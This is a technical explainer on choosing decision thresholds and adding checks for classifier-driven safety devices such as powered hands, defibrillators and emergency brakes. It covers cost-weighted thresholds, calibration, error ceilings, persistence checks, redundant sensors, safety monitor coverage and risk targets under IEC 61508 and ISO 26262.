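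Settings with equal expected cost lie on a straight line across the plot, whose slope is

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

The best setting is the point where the highest line of that slope touches the curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five negative cases for every positive one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false activation, the slope is 1/5, and the best setting moves far up the curve towards higher recall.

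For most devices the condition is much rarer than that. If it is present in one decision out of 1,000, the slope is about 20 even when a miss is 50 times worse than a false activation. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point is then worthwhile only if recall rises by at least 20 points.

The base rate appears in the slope but not in the rule for p, because a correct probability already takes it into account. A classifier's raw score often doesn't. Developers commonly train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the resulting scores are probabilities for a world in which the condition is present half the time. Elkan shows how to convert them, on the assumption that only the base rate has changed and that positives and negatives each look the same as before. In terms of odds (the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is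 absent), the conversion is

true odds = score odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

A score of 90% from a classifier trained on a balanced set corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the condition is present in one decision out of 1,000, the true odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the device should not act. A true probability of 2% corresponds to a raw score of about 95%. If a developer applied the 2% threshold directly to the raw scores, the device would act at true probabilities as low as about one in 50,000.

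### Calibration

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the condition is present in 10% of all decisions with a score of 10%. Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of decisions. A calibrated score therefore guarantees nothing about one particular shock. Calibration is useful in practice because, as *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out, a developer can change the weight given to each kind of error after training and just move the threshold.

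Van Calster and colleagues' cancer model was miscalibrated. It underestimated risk, and the women in the test had 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unneeded operation, the threshold for a well-calibrated model should be 10%, but for this model a threshold of 6% gave the least total harm on the test data. Using 6% instead of 10% would have reduced the harm by about 9%, though this estimate is probably optimistic because the same data were used to choose the threshold and to evaluate it. Worse miscalibration near the threshold can make using a model more harmful than treating everybody or nobody.

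Poor calibration is a particular problem for safety devices because unequal costs push their thresholds towards 0% or 100%. Few test cases have scores that extreme, so calibration errors are hard to see there. Brom and Weigang report that a standard correction, which rescales all of a model's scores with a single number, failed at the extreme end of the range. For classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan suggests finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability and using that score as the threshold. The developer needs to measure only one point well, but has to repeat the process whenever the costs or the base rate change.

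### Setting a ceiling instead

Some developers set a limit on the rate of one error and then choose the classifier and threshold that minimize the other, which avoids putting both errors on one scale. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. For example, a maker of powered hands could limit the rate of false closures and then seek the highest recall within that limit.

A ceiling has a clear advantage when the people harmed are not the people who benefit. The expected-cost rule adds everyone's harms and benefits together, so a large enough benefit to the owner can justify any number of injuries to strangers. A motorist who hits a car that braked for a shadow gets little from that car's pedestrian detector and has no say in its threshold. A ceiling limits the risk to such people however useful the device is to its owner. It also suits cases where people can't agree on how bad each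 kind of error is, because a regulator and a manufacturer may accept the same limit for different reasons.

Disagreement over costs doesn't always need to be settled. A developer can work out the best setting for every cost ratio that anybody seriously defends and see whether the choice changes. Provost and Fawcett describe a method that keeps only the classifiers that would be best under some combination of costs and base rate. At every threshold from 5% to 40%, Van Calster and colleagues' cancer model did better than operating extensively on everybody or on nobody, so the clinicians' disagreement didn't affect whether the model was worth using.

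Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity". The threshold needed to meet such a minimum depends on the classifier and the base rate, so the minimum has no fixed relation to the harm. The same is true of a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Suppose the scores for "present" and "absent" form two bell curves whose peaks are two standard deviations apart. With a ceiling of 10% on false positives, recall is at most 76%. If the condition is present in one decision out of ten, the threshold that gives these rates is best only for someone who considers a miss about 5 times as bad as a false positive. If it is present in one out of 1,000, they would have to consider a miss about 570 times as bad. Whoever picks the ceiling has implicitly judged how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, without writing that judgement down. A ceiling on harmful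 events per hour, derived from the risk that people will tolerate, avoids most of this problem.

Developers also need a margin below the ceiling, because they can only estimate the error rate from a sample. If a method keeps the rate at the ceiling only on average, the real rate has roughly a 50% chance of exceeding it, according to *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025). Brom and Weigang measured a similar effect in text classifiers that had to reach a target accuracy on the decisions they made without human help. Thresholds based on the best estimate from the sample missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that required statistical evidence that the target would be met reached it in all 190. Even a sound threshold may fail when conditions change. When the researchers set one for a commercial model in English, it met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language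 settings.

### Accuracy and F-scores

A developer who tunes a classifier for accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Provost and Fawcett doubt that this is true in any real application. They give the example of classifying mushrooms, where mistaking a poisonous one for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

F1, the most common F-score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). One more activation raises F1 only if its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1, so the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. If the best F1 is 0.6, the threshold is 30% whatever device the classifier controls, but 30% is appropriate only if a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false activation. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%. Maximising F1 therefore never gives a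 false activation more weight than a miss, which makes F1 the wrong measure for any device whose safe state is to do nothing.

F1 can also rank detectors wrongly when misses are the worse error. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compared four hypothetical cancer tests in a population where 20% have the disease. They scored each test by F1 and by net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus C_FP / C_FN times the share of false positives. They used a threshold of 10%, which makes C_FP / C_FN equal to 1/9.

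| Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.111 |
| 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.144 |
| 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.146 |
| 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.151 |

F1 gives the highest rank to the test that misses 40% of cancers. Variants of the score give recall more weight through a parameter called beta, but Assel and Vickers found that no fixed value works. With beta at 3, the score ranked the tests correctly at a prevalence of 20% but incorrectly at 12.5%.

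For a device in continuous use, net benefit is the number of demands answered per day minus false activations per day times C_FP / C_FN, the harm of a false activation relative to that of a missed demand. The recordings in Dan and colleagues' seizure-detection competition contained about 2.2 seizures a day. One entry had 99% recall and 290 false positives a day, while the winner had 37% recall and 1.34 false positives a day. If each false positive had triggered an action, the entry with higher recall would have been the better choice only if a missed seizure were more than about 210 times as bad as a false activation. The winner would have been worth switching on only if a miss were at least 1.7 times as bad. A manufacturer would need both of these figures, and F-scores don't provide them.

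### Maximising recall

Maximising recall without limit means setting C_FP to zero in the expected-cost rule, which lowers the threshold to zero and makes the device act all the time. Yet much advice on machine learning in safety systems amounts to making recall as high as possible. Gharib and colleagues, for instance, argue that measures for safety-critical systems should focus on false negatives and how they are distributed.

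People who advise putting recall first assume that false activations do little harm. That is mostly true of a machine guard that stops a robot arm, although workers disable guards that trip too often. The advice fails for a powered hand, whose developer should cap the rate of false closures and accept whatever recall that limit allows. It also fails for defibrillators and emergency brakes, because false and missed activations are both harmful. Gharib and Bondavalli (2019) acknowledge in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* that mistaking something else for a pedestrian can have consequences ranging from insignificant to catastrophic.

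The ROC curve usually flattens towards the top, so each additional point of recall adds more false positives than the last.

### Withholding a decision

Gharib and Bondavalli propose two thresholds instead of one. Above the upper threshold the classifier outputs "yes", below the lower one it outputs "no", and in between it outputs "I do not know". The expected-cost rule extends to this case. If withholding a decision costs C_W, it is the best option when C_W is less than both (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN, which is when p lies between

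C_W / C_FN and 1 − C_W / C_FP

Suppose the harm of a missed lethal rhythm is scored at 50, an unneeded shock at 10, and a few more seconds of analysis at 1. With a single threshold, the defibrillator should shock when the probability of a lethal rhythm is above 17%. If it can wait, it should shock above 90%, do nothing below 2% and keep analysing in between. This avoids many unneeded shocks, but only because waiting does little harm. If the harm of waiting is scored at 8, the range for further analysis shrinks to between 16% and 20%, and above 8.3 it disappears.

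Withholding a decision can also let a classifier meet ceilings on both error rates at once. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) simulated the two bell curves described above and set a ceiling of 10% on each error. No single threshold can meet both ceilings. Their method met both by leaving 42% of cases undecided, compared with 19% if the curves were known perfectly. When the peaks were three standard deviations apart, only 2% of cases stayed undecided. At least one error rate exceeded its ceiling in no more than 0.5% of simulation runs, well below the 5% the method allows.

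These ceilings apply only to the cases the classifier decides. With 42% undecided and up to 10% of the rest misclassified, the classifier immediately recognises between 52% and 58% of real demands. A single threshold with the same ceiling on false positives recognises 76%. Whether the device is safer depends on what happens to the undecided cases.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues added checks to ordinary classifiers that could reject a prediction instead of passing it on, and measured how well the checks singled out errors. On network-attack data, one combination of classifier and checks cut wrong outputs from 12.3% of all predictions to 2.5%, but it rejected 22.3% of predictions, and 56% of the rejected ones had been correct. On another dataset, the checks rejected nearly all the errors and almost no correct predictions. That result came from a component that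 recognises unfamiliar inputs, which works well only if the inputs that cause errors look different from the training data.

A simpler check, which rejected any prediction with a confidence below 80%, depended heavily on calibration. On the network data, it rejected 62% of one type of classifier's predictions but only 0.1% of another's. The second type was almost always more than 80% confident, even though 12% of its answers were wrong.

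A device has to do something physical while the classifier withholds a decision. A powered hand leaves its motor stopped, as it would if the classifier had output "absent". Two thresholds then behave like a single high one, and they help only if the device uses the time to collect more evidence. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a train can go into a safe state after several omissions in a row, but that aerospace systems cannot stop and have to continue without the missing answer. They suggest that omissions by a pedestrian detector would probably trigger emergency braking, which would be a false activation whenever the road is empty. At ten decisions a second and the omission rate from the network data, the detector would produce an omission, and therefore a reason to brake, about twice a second.

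## Checks between the classifier and the device

The simplest way to collect more evidence is to wait for the classifier's next decision, as a persistence check does. Designers can also consult another sensor, involve the user or limit what the device does when it acts. These methods reduce the number of false activations or the harm each one does, but they also add delay, cause missed detections or reduce performance.

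### Persistence checks

A classifier that makes ten decisions a second with a false-positive rate of 1% produces 360 false positives an hour. If the device waits for three positives in a row and errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive decisions are all false positives is 0.01³, or one in a million. The device then activates falsely about once every 28 hours.

Since errors come in runs, the real figure is usually much worse. If each false positive makes the next one 50% likely, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, which is 2,500 times higher than if errors were independent. The 360 false positives an hour form about 180 runs, and 45 of those last long enough to trigger the device. The check still prevents three quarters of the false activations, but it would have prevented 99.99% of them if errors were independent.

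The check also lowers recall. If the classifier recognises the condition in 95% of decisions and these detections are independent, it gets three in a row right about 86% of the time (0.95³). If correct detections also come in runs, the figure lies between 86% and 95%. When the condition lasts longer than three decisions, the device has further chances to activate, so the check mostly delays activation. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels four metres while the device waits for two more decisions.

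A less strict rule requires k positives among the last n decisions. If each decision is positive with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least k positives in n decisions is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j decisions out of n. With p set to the recall per decision, the formula gives the chance of detecting a demand within n decisions. It doesn't directly give the number of false activations, because successive windows overlap. For that, Abraham (2025), in *Randomizing a Sliding M-of-N Detector to Control False Alarm Rate*, uses an approximation that holds when n × p is small:

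false activations per decision ≈ C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

The table applies both formulas to the classifier above.

| Positives required | Average time between false activations | Chance of detection within n decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10 seconds | 95% |
| 2 of 3 | 8.5 minutes | 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 28 hours | 86% |
| 3 of 5 | 4.8 hours | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 30 days | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 32 years | 77% |

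The 4-of-5 rule does better than the 3-of-3 rule in both columns, although it needs at least one more decision before acting. The figures in the middle column hold only if errors are independent. If each false positive makes the next one 50% likely, the 5-of-5 rule produces a false activation every five minutes instead of every 32 years. A developer therefore has to measure how long runs of errors last before relying on such a check. Some brain implants use this kind of voting, and longer detection times in implanted defibrillators serve the same purpose.

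A developer who wants fewer false activations can tighten the persistence check or raise the classifier's threshold. Abraham compared the two at the same false-alarm rate in a model of radar and sonar detection with increasing background clutter. With a strong signal, raising the threshold was usually slightly better. With a weak signal in the heaviest clutter, raising the threshold made detection at least 17 times slower than tightening the check did, because the classifier rarely produced a positive. This favours a low threshold followed by a strict check, but the model assumes that the classifier's decisions are independent. When errors come in long runs, tightening the check may not help, and a higher threshold may be needed.

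The device also needs a rule for when to stop. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) derives formulas for alarms that need several readings in a row to start and several to clear. With the error rates above, a device that starts after three positives but stops at the first negative is off for 14% of a long demand. If it also needs three negatives to stop, it is off for only 0.04%, but the time it spends active by mistake triples, from one millionth of idle time to three millionths. A powered hand would therefore squeeze for longer each time it wrongly closed.

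Averaging the readings before comparing them with the threshold also reduces errors but adds delay. In a calculated example with one reading a second, Adnan set the threshold so that the false alarm and missed alarm rates were equal. Averaging over two readings made both rates 7.9%, with an average delay of 1.33 seconds. Averaging over eight lowered both rates to 0.3% but increased the average delay to 3.1 seconds.

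### A second sensor

A classifier that makes a mistake often repeats it in its next decision. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is less likely to make the same mistake. For example, low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect radar.

Requiring two outputs to agree before the device acts lowers both false activations and recall, while letting either one trigger it raises both. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (Driving Vision News, 2025) reports on a talk by the head of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. He said that a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) signals a hazard will brake unnecessarily about three times as often as a car with one sensor. Majority voting, where the device acts if at least two of three sensors agree, is a compromise. If the sensors are independent and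 each has a false-positive rate of 1%, two or more give a false positive together about 0.03% of the time.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the loss in recall. The researchers ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each object. The results within ten metres of the car were as follows:

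| Rule | Share of objects found |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 81.3% |
| Lidar alone | 84.4% |
| Both must agree | 70.9% |
| Either is enough | 94.8% |

A rule that requires the camera and lidar to agree would miss 29% of nearby objects, compared with 16% for lidar alone. The study counted only real objects, so it doesn't show how many false detections the rule would remove. The best rule also varies with the object. For 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, the camera detected the object and lidar did not, so requiring agreement would discard many correct detections of small objects.

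A vote works only for yes-or-no decisions. For outputs such as the position of a lane, Mobileye describes using three systems. A primary system estimates the position, a guardian checks the estimate, and a fallback supplies another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. If the systems fail independently, each with probability ε, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε².

### Errors with a common cause

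Two channels often fail together because something affects both of them. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, and two classifiers that learned from the same images may have learned the same mistake. Multiplying their error rates then gives a figure that is far too low. If both channels have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

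If two channels are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 0.6% of the time, so the second channel removes only about 40% of the first channel's errors instead of 99%.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly errors were correlated in pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. These were toy problems, and the exact values may not carry over to modern driving systems, but they show that independently trained networks can still make correlated errors.

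Different kinds of sensors do better. Cao and colleagues' two detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects within ten metres, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. However, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a hazard analysis that identified reflective and transparent objects as a problem for both cameras and lidar. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) find that redundancy protects well against conditions that disable one type of sensor, but can fail with software faults, calibration faults and combinations of faults.

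For conventional hardware, engineers use a beta-factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all channels at once. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta-factors for petroleum industry safety equipment on operating experience. A new classifier has no operating record. Test data can replace one, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

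Designers can at least remove the known causes of shared failures. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a driverless freight train with two camera channels that have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication link between them. Fog or snow can still corrupt both images, but the researchers expect at least one channel to recognise this and report a fault. The other remaining risk is that the two classifiers evaluate images similarly, so the researchers test for this instead of assuming independence.

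Classifiers can share many of their misses but few of their false positives, as did the seizure detectors that Dan and colleagues compared. Requiring two of those detectors to agree would remove many false positives and lower recall only slightly.

### Arming, confirmation and veto

An arming step lets the device act only after the user, or some other signal, has switched it to a ready state. If a powered hand produces 36 false activations an hour without an arming step, and its wearer arms it for ten minutes of each hour, six would remain if the errors were spread evenly. If errors are three times as frequent during those ten minutes as during the rest of the hour, 13.5 remain. The wearer also has to remember to arm the hand and spend time doing it. Arming doesn't suit a device such as an emergency brake, because the user can't predict when it will be needed.

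With confirmation, the device proposes an action and waits for the user to approve it. With a veto, it acts unless the user cancels within a set time. The two differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing. A defibrillator that needed its patient's approval would never treat an unconscious person, but one that allowed a veto would. A powered hand should do nothing if its wearer is distracted, so confirmation suits it better.

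If users cancel 90% of false activations and 2% of correct ones, a veto reduces false activations from 36 an hour to 3.6 and recall from 95% to 93%. Waiting for a possible veto also delays every correct action. The cancellation rates depend on how often the device asks. Adnan describes the hours before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, when operators received an alarm every two or three seconds. In the last ten minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. Nobody can judge each alarm properly at that rate, so designers need to reduce false positives before they ask a person to check the rest.

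A second signal can also veto commands automatically. For example, a brain-computer interface can ignore commands during eye movements. This avoids the delay of asking the user, but it blocks any real command that coincides with the veto signal.

### Lockouts and limits on the action

A lockout prevents the device from acting again for a fixed time T after each action. If false activations would otherwise occur at random F times an hour, their number falls to

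F / (1 + F × T)

With F at 36, a five-minute lockout leaves nine false activations an hour, but the nine lockouts disable the device for 45 minutes of every hour, so it would miss three quarters of unpredictable demands. With F at 3, the lockout disables the device for only 12 minutes an hour but prevents few false activations. Lockouts are most useful against long runs of errors that get past a persistence check, because they stop such a run from triggering the device repeatedly.

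The device can also act more weakly when the classifier is less certain. The expected-cost rule then gives a separate threshold for each step up in strength. For example, gentle braking might do 1 unit of harm on an empty road and prevent 20 units when there is an obstacle, while full braking adds another 20 units of harm and prevents another 30. The car should brake gently above a probability of 1/21, or about 5%, and fully above 20/50, or 40%. A car that could only brake fully would have a single threshold of about 30%, so the graded response starts earlier and reserves full braking for stronger evidence. But the car also brakes gently for many more false positives, which may annoy its driver and surprise the driver behind.

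Limits on force, speed or dose reduce the severity of an error whatever caused it. Halving the speed of a moving part cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and a cap on the total dose per hour limits the damage from even a very long run of errors. Unlike a persistence check, such limits don't rely on errors being independent. But they also apply to needed actions, so a hand too weak to hurt a finger may be too weak to hold a full saucepan.

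Some limits vary with the situation. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a "shield", a program that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The shield keeps the vehicle further from each obstacle than its braking distance, which is

mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

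If the load doubles the vehicle's mass, the braking distance doubles too, and a shield that still uses the old mass lets the vehicle go too fast to stop in time. Collisions occurred in the simulation when the mass or braking force changed and the shield kept its old values. The researchers propose updating the shield automatically whenever the description of the vehicle changes.

### Safety monitors and their coverage

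A safety monitor is a separate system that detects hazardous behaviour by the main controller and triggers a corrective action, such as emergency braking. Its coverage is the share of hazardous situations in which it detects the problem and prevents the accident:

accidents per hour = hazardous situations per hour × (1 − coverage)

This suggests that a developer could demonstrate safety by measuring the coverage of a simple monitor once, then multiplying it by the hazard rate of each new version of the controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this reasoning in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022) and found that it can fail.

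Coverage is an average over different kinds of hazard, and retraining the controller changes the mix. For example, a monitor might prevent 90% of accidents from easy hazards and 20% from hard ones. If a controller creates 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, coverage is 76% and 24 accidents happen. Suppose that after retraining it creates 20 easy hazards and 30 hard ones. The number of hazards has halved, but coverage has fallen to 48% and accidents have risen to 26. Removing easy hazards alone would lower coverage without adding accidents, so accidents increase only if some hard hazards become more frequent.

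Terrosi and colleagues saved five successive versions of a learned driving controller and tested each in 2,400 simulated trips. They let every trip run until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it with a lidar-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. In default traffic, the monitor's coverage was 76% with the second version of the controller and 57% with the fifth. The reversal was clearest when they doubled the number of other vehicles.

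| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it, even though the monitor hadn't changed. A developer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

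These cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and the researchers present the result as proof that the effect exists, without estimating how common it is. Even one example shows that coverage is not a fixed property of the monitor. A developer therefore has to test the controller and monitor together after each retraining, so a separate monitor saves much less than it seemed to.

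The same reasoning applies to a monitor that blocks false activations. If retraining removes the false closures of a powered hand that the monitor catches easily, most of the remaining ones may be those it lets through.

A monitor that triggers an action also produces false activations. The monitor in the simulation raised an alert in 0.4% to 1% of the steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, that is 144 to 360 alerts an hour, though several in a row might cause the car to brake only once. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, this share doubled between the first and fifth versions of the controller. None of these alerts could cause a crash in the simulation, because the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. On a real road, some might cause rear-end collisions, so the experiment probably overstates the monitor's benefit. Lundteigen and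 Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, note that even a shutdown into a safe state can cause lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while operators restart the plant.

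## Deriving a target from the harm that can be tolerated

A designer who adds checks and limits to a device also has to know when it has enough of them. Safety engineers work this out backwards from the injury. They name a hazard, such as a powered hand closing on a finger, and set a tolerable rate for the injuries it causes. Dividing this rate by the chance that one false activation causes such an injury gives the number of false activations the device may produce:

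false activations allowed per hour = tolerable injuries per hour / P(injury per false activation)

The engineers then share this allowance out among the parts of the device. They call the whole procedure top-down allocation.

### From injuries to single decisions

Suppose the maker of a powered hand will tolerate 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour of use, or one in ten million hours. For someone who wears the hand ten hours a day, that is one serious injury in about 2,700 years, but 100,000 such wearers would have about 36 a year in total. Suppose also that 5% of false closures catch a finger, that the wearer reacts too late in 20% of those cases, and that 10% of the resulting injuries are serious. One false closure in 1,000 then causes a serious injury, so the hand can close falsely at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours.

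If the classifier decides ten times a second and every false positive closes the hand, keeping false closures below 10⁻⁴ an hour requires a false-positive rate below 10⁻⁴/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per decision. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is 360,000 times too high. Better training is unlikely to close a gap that large, so the hand needs further checks. If errors were independent, waiting for three positives in a row would be enough, because it would reduce false closures to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. But if after each false positive there is a 50% chance that the next decision is one too, the same check allows 4.5 false closures an hour, which is 45,000 times the limit.

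The designer can also make each false closure less dangerous. If softer fingertips and a weaker motor lowered the chance that a false closure causes serious injury to 1 in 100,000, the hand could close falsely once in 100 hours without causing more injuries. The maker needs good evidence for this estimate too. If the true chance is ten times higher, the hand will injure ten times as many people as expected, however carefully the maker measured the classifier's error rate.

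### Sharing out the allowance

Several faults, such as a classifier error or a short circuit in the motor electronics, can close the hand on their own. Their rates add up, so the designer has to split the 10⁻⁴ an hour between them. The classifier and its checks might get 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour and the electronics 3 × 10⁻⁵, with the rest held in reserve.

Barriers that must all fail before the hand closes have the opposite effect, because their failure probabilities multiply. If a pressure sensor in the palm blocks 99 out of 100 false closures, the classifier and its persistence check can be allowed to produce 5 × 10⁻³ false closures an hour instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This holds only if the sensor blocks the same share of the false closures that get past the persistence check.

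Cost also affects how much of the allowance the classifier gets. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data and the errors that remain, including the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design.

### Where the tolerable rate comes from

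The first number, the tolerable rate of injury, has to be agreed on because it can't be calculated. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a particular context, and they call for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to settle it together. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military use. The limit should be low enough to protect people from injury but not so low that it keeps a useful device off the market.

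Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four principles that engineers can use to justify a limit for a car:

- **At least as good:** the new system must be as safe as a comparable one already in use.
- **Positive risk balance:** it must prevent more harm than it causes.
- **Minimal endogenous mortality:** it must add little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.
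- **As low as reasonably possible:** its maker must keep reducing the risk until further measures would be unreasonable.

Each principle needs a benchmark. For example, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a self-driving car must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour to match the average German driver. The choice of principle matters most to bystanders, because a positive risk balance has the same weakness as the expected-cost rule.

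### Precision as a target

Precision, the share of activations that are right, depends on the demand rate, but the number of injuries from false activations doesn't. At the allowance of 10⁻⁴ false activations an hour and a recall of 95%, precision is 99.99% for a device with one real demand an hour and about 52% for a device with one a year, though both injure people by false activation equally often. A buyer might prefer a simpler requirement, such as "99% of activations must be right", but only the first device would meet it.

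A fixed precision of 99% would be wrong for both devices. It would let the first activate falsely about once every 104 hours, 96 times the allowance. It would limit the second to about one false activation every 900,000 hours, 91 times stricter than necessary. Precision still matters to anyone who has to judge whether a particular activation is real, so a maker may want a separate target for it.

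### Failure bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in high-demand or continuous mode, each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. For systems that face less than one demand a year, each level is a range for the average probability that the system fails on demand.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Probability of failure on demand |
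|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 0.001% to 0.01% |

If a missed detection is the only possible failure, the last column is one minus recall, so a recall of 95% falls within SIL 1 and SIL 2 needs more than 99%. If a demand comes every hour, the hourly column applies instead. A recall of 95% then means 0.05 missed demands an hour, which is 5,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

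Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, use the same hourly bands for trains in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They cite the Copenhagen Metro, where door management is at SIL 3 and speed control at SIL 4. They point out that developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in AI models, far short of these levels. Accuracy is measured per decision and the bands are defined by failures per hour, but at ten decisions a second, even 99% accuracy means 360 errors an hour.

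The powered hand's allowance of 10⁻⁴ false closures an hour is ten times the upper limit of SIL 1, but the classifier in the example can't meet even this looser target on its own.

### Dangerous failures and spurious trips

The bands limit only dangerous failures, which IEC 61508 defines as failures that stop a safety function from working when it is needed or that put the equipment into a hazardous state. If a fault triggers the function needlessly and the equipment goes into its safe state, the standard classes this as a safe failure. Engineers call it a spurious trip, and the bands do not limit it.

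These labels fit an emergency stop, where a missed detection is the dangerous failure and a false activation is the spurious trip. For a powered hand, the labels are reversed because the safe state is a stopped motor. An engineer who copied the labels from an emergency stop would classify false closures as spurious trips and set no limit on them.

A defibrillator has no safe state, so its designer has to define two safety functions. One is to shock a lethal rhythm, with a target for failures on demand. The other is to withhold the shock from every other rhythm, with a target for failures per hour. A machine's safe state can also depend on the situation. For example, a train is normally safe when it stops, but not if it stops inside a burning tunnel.

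### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers rarely start from a numerical injury rate. ISO 26262 gives each hazard a class for severity, exposure and controllability, whose definitions Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote and examine:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
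- **Exposure** is E2 if the failure could do harm during less than 1% of operating time, E3 for 1% to 10%, and E4 for more than 10%.
- **Controllability** is C1 if more than 99% of the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

The three classes together determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, or "quality management" if ordinary development practice is enough. Suppose a car could brake hard on a motorway for no reason, which might kill somebody (S3). If other cars follow closely for more than a tenth of driving time (E4) and many of their drivers couldn't avoid a crash (C3), the hazard gets level D, the strictest. If the designer limits the braking so that more than 99% of those drivers could avoid a crash, controllability improves to C1 and the level falls to B.

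This is the same allocation in coarse steps. The required level is less demanding when the situation is rarer or recovery is easier, just as more false activations are tolerable when each one is less likely to injure someone.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, where a part doesn't meet its specification. If a camera and its classifier work as designed but still mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, that isn't a malfunction. In 2022, ISO published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

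### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 separates two numbers. The acceptance criterion expresses the level of risk that counts as reasonable. The validation target is a value that the maker uses to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a distance to drive without a false activation. An annex to the standard gives a formula that closely resembles the calculation for the powered hand:

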